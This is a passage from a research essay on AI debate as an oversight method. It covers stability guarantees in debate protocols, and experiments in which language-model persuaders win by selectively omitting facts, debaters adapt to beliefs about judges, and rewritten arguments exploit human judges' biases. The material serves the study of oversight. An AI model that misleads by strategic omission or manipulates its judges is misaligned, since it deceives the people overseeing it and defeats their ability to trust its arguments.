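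Alice picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low. If the judge could check that range immediately, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She would also average zero by saying that 0.9 is too high. To profit, she has to know something about the factors that Bob doesn't.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose her answer is right and depends on 100 subclaims, all true and necessary. Bob says that exactly one of them is false and gives each a 0.99 chance of being true. If he were right, her answer would certainly be wrong, yet his estimate for any subclaim she picks is off by only 0.01, so she gains very little by exposing him.

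Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A small ρ means that occasional errors in the subclaims rarely make the conclusion wrong. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has a ρ of 100.

A conclusion that depends on a majority can be much more stable. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the result, which gives a ρ of about 4. If only 50 studies support the drug, one wrong study can overturn the result, and ρ is 50.

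The guarantee has two parts:

- If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and can present a stable argument, she earns at least a certain minimum on average, whatever Bob does.
- If Alice often gives wrong answers, some strategy lets Bob keep her average reward below that minimum, even when her arguments are unstable and she has obfuscated them.

Training should therefore push Alice towards correct answers. A true claim that has only unstable arguments loses, so the protocol rejects some correct answers to avoid accepting false ones. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can invalidate them.

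The guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice can still win with a wrong answer to a particular question. It also assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then adapts to it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training Bob several times for each time Alice is trained. They describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, the bound includes a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. The bound would be hopelessly large for 99 studies at once, even though the majority of studies is their own example of a stable argument.

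### Checking at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a protocol that removes several of these limits. Alice gives both the subclaims and her answers to them. Bob first calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors. If ρ is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one the judge can settle.

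Bob can catch Alice in a false claim without knowing which of her subclaims are false. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. If each false claim rests on an argument with the same structure, he catches her with probability at least 1/64 over three rounds. About 300 repetitions would give him a 99% chance of catching her at least once, whereas the full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom.

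This guarantee holds for each question, and neither debater can do better than to play honestly, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. If every split has a ρ of at least 4, there are three rounds, and no two claims at the bottom lead to the same question for the judge, then Bob and the judge must together consult human judgment at least 52 times to be right 90% of the time. This count includes Bob's predictions of what the judge would say. Cleverer rules alone won't remove this requirement, so researchers would have to make further assumptions about how people judge.

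### What these protocols assume about the judge

All four papers aim for correct verdicts with limited resources, and none includes a judge model in the sense of a debater's beliefs about which arguments the judge already has. Three represent human judgment as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question. The debaters can consult the oracle too, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* interprets as an AI system's ability to predict what a person would say. The debaters therefore know how the judge would answer a question. Because her answer doesn't depend on what she has heard before, they never have to wonder, as the suspect does, whether she has already spoken to the butcher. The paper on the judge's reading time uses a fixed checking procedure instead of an oracle, and this procedure has no beliefs either.

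In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities are beliefs about Alice's subclaims. At the last step they are in effect predictions of the judge's answer, but they aren't beliefs about what the judge knows or suspects. A Bob who understood the judge perfectly would play the same way as one who had only learned to predict the judge's answers.

The protocols also don't require Alice to reveal everything she knows. She can withhold any number of considerations, provided that the subclaims she presents settle the question. Li and colleagues build this condition into the rule for combining subclaims, which may accept a split of the question only if correct answers to the parts guarantee a correct answer to the whole. They also require that people can easily verify that the rule meets this condition.

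This requirement is hard to meet when the judge is unaware of something relevant. Suppose Alice splits the question of how good a drug is into subclaims about its effectiveness and leaves out its interactions with other drugs. The rule should reject this split, but a judge who has never heard of drug interactions would see nothing wrong with it, and all the later checks would confirm true statements about effectiveness. The prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lists two related problems as unsolved: systematic errors in human judgment, and debaters who hide information in their subclaims.

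## What experiments with AI debaters show about selective argument

Whether AI debaters hide information, and whether anyone notices, are questions for experiments. The logical and economic models lead to four predictions that researchers can test on language models:

- Debaters adapt what they say to what they believe about the judge, as the murder suspect does when he picks an alibi.
- They omit decisive evidence that hurts their case.
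- An equally informed opponent brings that evidence out.
- Judges hold one-sided silence against a debater.

To observe withholding, researchers need to know which arguments a debater had, which ones it presented, and which verdict the full set supports. Most debate experiments record only the judge's accuracy or each debater's win rate. A judge may go wrong because a debater withheld an argument, because nobody noticed the argument, or because she misread the arguments she was given, and researchers can't tell which from her accuracy alone.

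### Adapting to the judge

The most direct evidence comes from MindGames, a persuasion game that Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* The game has a persuader and a target, who must choose among three policy proposals. Nine facts describe how the proposals affect outcomes such as the speed of AI development, and each player likes some outcomes and dislikes others. The persuader knows all nine facts, but the target knows only five.

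Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. If the target learns two particular facts, it switches to A. If it learns all four missing facts, it chooses B, which the persuader doesn't want either. The target is a scripted program that updates credulously on what it is told. The rules stop persuaders from stating false facts, and the target would have chosen differently with all the evidence, so every win depends on a misleading omission.

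Moore and colleagues calculated that a persuader who discloses six randomly drawn facts, with repeats allowed, wins by chance only 7.5% of the time. We get the same figure if only one of the sixteen possible selections from the four missing facts wins.

In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other half, it had to ask, and the target answered truthfully but volunteered nothing. Moore, Cooper and colleagues repeated the game with a newer model in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). The table gives the share of games each kind of persuader won, from about 200 games per condition.

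| Persuader | Could see what the target knew and valued | Had to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 124 human participants | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024) | 78% | Not significantly above a 10% baseline |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | 65% | 6% |

When the models could see the target's knowledge and values, they chose the right facts to disclose far more often than people did. They must have been adapting to the target, because its knowledge and values changed from game to game. When the models had to find out what the target knew and valued, they asked too few questions and disclosed too many facts. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed about 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. A persuader can't undo disclosing too much, because the target then settles on the third proposal.

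The models were weak mainly at getting the information. When Moore and colleagues made o1-preview choose on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80% of games, though they ran only 20. Models released since o3 may also have learned to ask. In the simplest form of debate, however, a debater can't question the judge, so it would have to guess what she knows.

These experiments support the prediction that debaters adapt. But the researchers always revealed the target's knowledge and values together, so we can't tell how much the models relied on a judge model rather than on beliefs about the target's values.

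In the 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues also replaced the scripted target with people who role-played the assigned values. When persuaders had to find out what the target knew and valued, o3 won 51% of 43 games and human persuaders won 34% of 44. Neither did significantly better or worse when shown this information. The researchers suggest that people respond to rhetoric and reveal more about themselves than the scripted target did. With human targets, a win no longer proves that the persuader misled by omission, because a person might choose proposal A even after hearing all nine facts. The researchers excluded 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned values, and another 47 because the players didn't finish.

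Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examine a different kind of adaptation in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 moral and other subjective questions, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when the wording changed. Each model then chose which side to defend before a judge whose description clashed with its own view. For example, a model that put duty above retribution had to persuade a judge described as vindictive.

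All four models switched sides much more often when they had a description of the judge than when they had none (p < 0.0001). The description was false, since the actual judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku with instructions to stay objective. The result is therefore clean evidence that a debater's belief about the judge affects its choices, whether or not the belief is true. But Carro and colleagues didn't observe withholding, because the models were choosing a side rather than deciding which arguments to leave out. The models' belief was also about the judge's opinions, not about which arguments the judge held.

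The models' win rates don't show how much they withheld, either. The models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed, but that could be because they withheld less, because they had better arguments, or because the judge shared their views. The last explanation is hard to dismiss, since the judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing.

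### Leaving out damaging evidence

MindGames also provides the best evidence that models can omit facts that would hurt their case. When o1-preview could see what the target knew and valued, it almost never revealed so much that the target moved to the third proposal. When it couldn't see this, it revealed too much about an eighth of the time. The model had the same kinds of facts in both conditions, so it withheld the damaging ones more reliably when it could identify them.

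This shows an ability under instructions to win, but not how often a model would omit damaging evidence without them. The instruction is less artificial than it sounds, because debate also rewards winning. But MindGames offers no honest way to win, whereas a debater with the better case can often win by telling the judge everything. The game therefore doesn't show how a model would behave if it could win honestly.

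In Carro and colleagues' study, a debater that argued against its original view presumably left out some of its reasons for that view. But the instructions forbade debaters to concede or abandon the side they were defending, so the omission would show that the models followed the rules of advocacy, and it might not have affected the verdict.

The experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) looks ideal for observing omission. It used four short mysteries with known culprits from a collection called True Detective. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the whole story and could interpret the facts differently but not invent any. The human judges read the debate but not the story.

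But the debaters did not decide what to leave out. Before the debates, GPT-4.1 picked out facts for and against each suspect, and the researchers then wrote a plan that fixed which facts each side would use in which speech. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party, and the culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet. The heels are part of the main reason listed against her, but they appear in none of the reasons listed for the side that accuses a colonel. If that side doesn't mention the heels, it is because of the plan. A transcript of such a debate is selective, but it doesn't show how likely a debater is to withhold facts on its own.

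### What an opponent brings out

The early successes of AI debate came from studies in 2023 and 2024 in which two debaters argued about a question on a long passage that only they could read. Judges often did better after a debate than after a consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer. An opponent who has read the passage can quote whatever the other side left out, so these results fit the prediction that an informed opponent reveals hidden evidence.

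*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. Some of the gains in earlier experiments therefore probably came from getting evidence to the judge, not from helping her check an argument. This is disappointing for debate as a general method of supervision, but it makes the earlier experiments more relevant to the study of withholding, where an opponent needs to get missing evidence to the judge. Still, a rise in accuracy doesn't show that either debater withheld evidence, since the two may just have picked different quotations.

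Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, where the judge sees the whole problem. A proposer solves a programming or logic problem and defends its solution. A critic may agree or disagree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles to compare this setup with a consultancy that had no critic. Their score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

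| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points, not significant |

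In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking of their own when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the share that included checking fell from 67–82% in consultancies to 16–31% in debates. An opponent can therefore make a judge less careful. Milgrom and Roberts leave out this possibility because they assume the judge uses the evidence correctly once she has it.

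Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. That makes sense when a proposer defends one visible solution, because one good objection can defeat it. Other debates can require more than one reply, as in the murder case, where the prosecutor needed two replies to defeat two alibis.

Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts, which doesn't show whether a debater withheld information. A proposer with a wrong solution may have hidden a known flaw or made an honest mistake, and a critic that endorses the solution may have missed the flaw or kept quiet about it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a capable opponent can expose errors in a visible answer if the judge pays the right kind of attention.

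Liu and colleagues' results seem to count against relying on an opponent. They rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by returning repeatedly to an early point, using fallacies or jargon, or adding length. Each of 369 participants judged one of the 68 debates they produced. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped the side accusing an innocent suspect as well as the side accusing the culprit.

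However, the opponent could not respond to the rewriting. The researchers left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the original debate, and their rules barred new evidence from the rebuttals. They also kept only rewritten debates that shifted at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6 points therefore measure how much people were affected by manipulation that had already passed this selection and went unanswered. An opponent who could reply freely might reduce the effect.

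The longer speeches most closely resemble the selective use of evidence, because they gave the manipulated side an extra reason and extra facts while the opponent's case stayed the same. They produced the largest estimated shift, 11.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any one technique.

Speaking order may also matter, although the evidence conflicts. When debaters took turns, Carro and colleagues' AI judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Liu and colleagues' human judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, so each figure comes from only two stories, and the difference could reflect how hard those stories were.

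### How judges treat missing evidence

None of these experiments directly tests whether judges become suspicious of silence. The scripted target in MindGames is designed so that it can't become suspicious. The human targets in the follow-up could have wondered what the persuader was hiding, but their choices alone don't show whether they did.

Liu and colleagues asked participants about bias after they had given their verdicts. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other participants. People may discount an argument once they see that it is manipulative, or they may be readier to call a side biased once they have rejected it. In either case, they were reacting to how a debater spoke, so we can't infer how they would react to something a debater left unsaid.

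Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested whether AI judges suspend judgment when the evidence calls for it. The judges received a claim with a record of evidence, and could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. The main test used 150 claims whose evidence the dataset's creators had labelled as conflicting. Four individual models ruled for one side on 21.3% to 48.0% of these claims, and a panel of three models that decided by majority vote did so on 18.7%.

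One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 0.96. In the instructions, Xu had described the "conflicting" label in detail, forbidden the judges to reduce such cases to one side, and given three examples.

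The judges often recognized the conflict when they weren't giving a verdict. Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided, and two of the models identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. In those cases they had reached a verdict where the grounded labelling would leave the question undecided.

In these cases the judges saw evidence for both sides, so the test didn't measure how they respond to silence. Xu also looked at claims with insufficient evidence, and the judges picked a side at broadly similar rates. These claims are closer to the problem of withholding, but the evidence was missing from a dataset, and the judges had no reason to ask who had removed it. Models that seldom use the option to suspend judgment may also fail to discount a debater's silence, though that is a guess. The exact rates depend on the dataset's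 labels, which Xu could not confirm independently.

### A direct test

A direct test would fix the attack graph, vary what researchers tell the debater about the judge, and record which arguments the debater leaves out. In the murder case, for example, a language model would play the suspect and receive all six arguments and the attacks between them. Researchers would tell it which arguments the detective already holds, and it would choose which of c (the twin), d (the butcher's job), e (the firing) and f (Venice) to reveal. The grounded labelling would supply the verdict, so the test wouldn't need a human judge at first.

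| The detective already holds | New arguments that win a verdict of innocence |
|---|---|
| a, b | c; d; c and e; d and f; c, d and e; c, d and f |
| a, b, e | c; c and d |
| a, b, f | d; c and d |
| a, b, e, f | None |

Any fixed selection wins in at most two of the first three rows. If each row comes up equally often, a debater that ignores the information about the detective wins at most two thirds of the time, so a reliably higher win rate is evidence of adaptation. The debater's choices are even more informative than its win rate. A debater that adapts should stop relying on the twin alone when it learns that the detective knows about Venice, and stop relying on the butcher's job alone when it learns that she knows about the firing.

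The researchers could separate withholding from ignorance by asking a fresh copy of the model, with no side to defend, whether Venice undermines the story about the twin. If the copy doesn't see the connection, the debater may have left Venice out by oversight. They should also run a version of the test that rewards the debater when the detective reaches the pooled verdict, instead of for winning. If both versions allow plenty of words and the debater makes misleading omissions more often when rewarded for winning, that would suggest the omissions come from its goal rather than a lack of space.

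The model should work with many unfamiliar stories built on graphs of different shapes. Otherwise, it may only learn lessons specific to one story, such as that alibis about twins are risky. Researchers would also have to decide whether it picks arguments from a numbered list or writes free text. With a list, they can record omissions exactly, but the model can't make new arguments or use clever wording. With free text, someone would need to code lies separately, since the graph doesn't show them.

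Adding a prosecutor tests whether an opponent brings out the evidence. The prosecutor holds all six arguments in one version and lacks f in another. The researchers would record how often f reaches the detective and whether she changes her verdict, to distinguish a prosecutor who fails to present f from a detective who fails to use it.

Testing whether judges draw inferences from silence requires a separate experiment. It could use the earlier case, in which the judge thinks the twin is equally likely to have been in Amsterdam or away, and the suspect says nothing about it. Researchers would give different judges the same transcript but tell them different probabilities, q, that the suspect can prove where his twin was. A strategic judge should then put the probability of Amsterdam at (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is about 44% when q is 0.2 and 17% when q is 0.8. A credulous judge would stay at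 50% in both cases.

The researchers could then repeat the experiment without mentioning the twin's whereabouts to the judge. If she holds a debater's silence against them only when somebody has raised the subject, she can reason about withheld evidence but doesn't think to do so unprompted.
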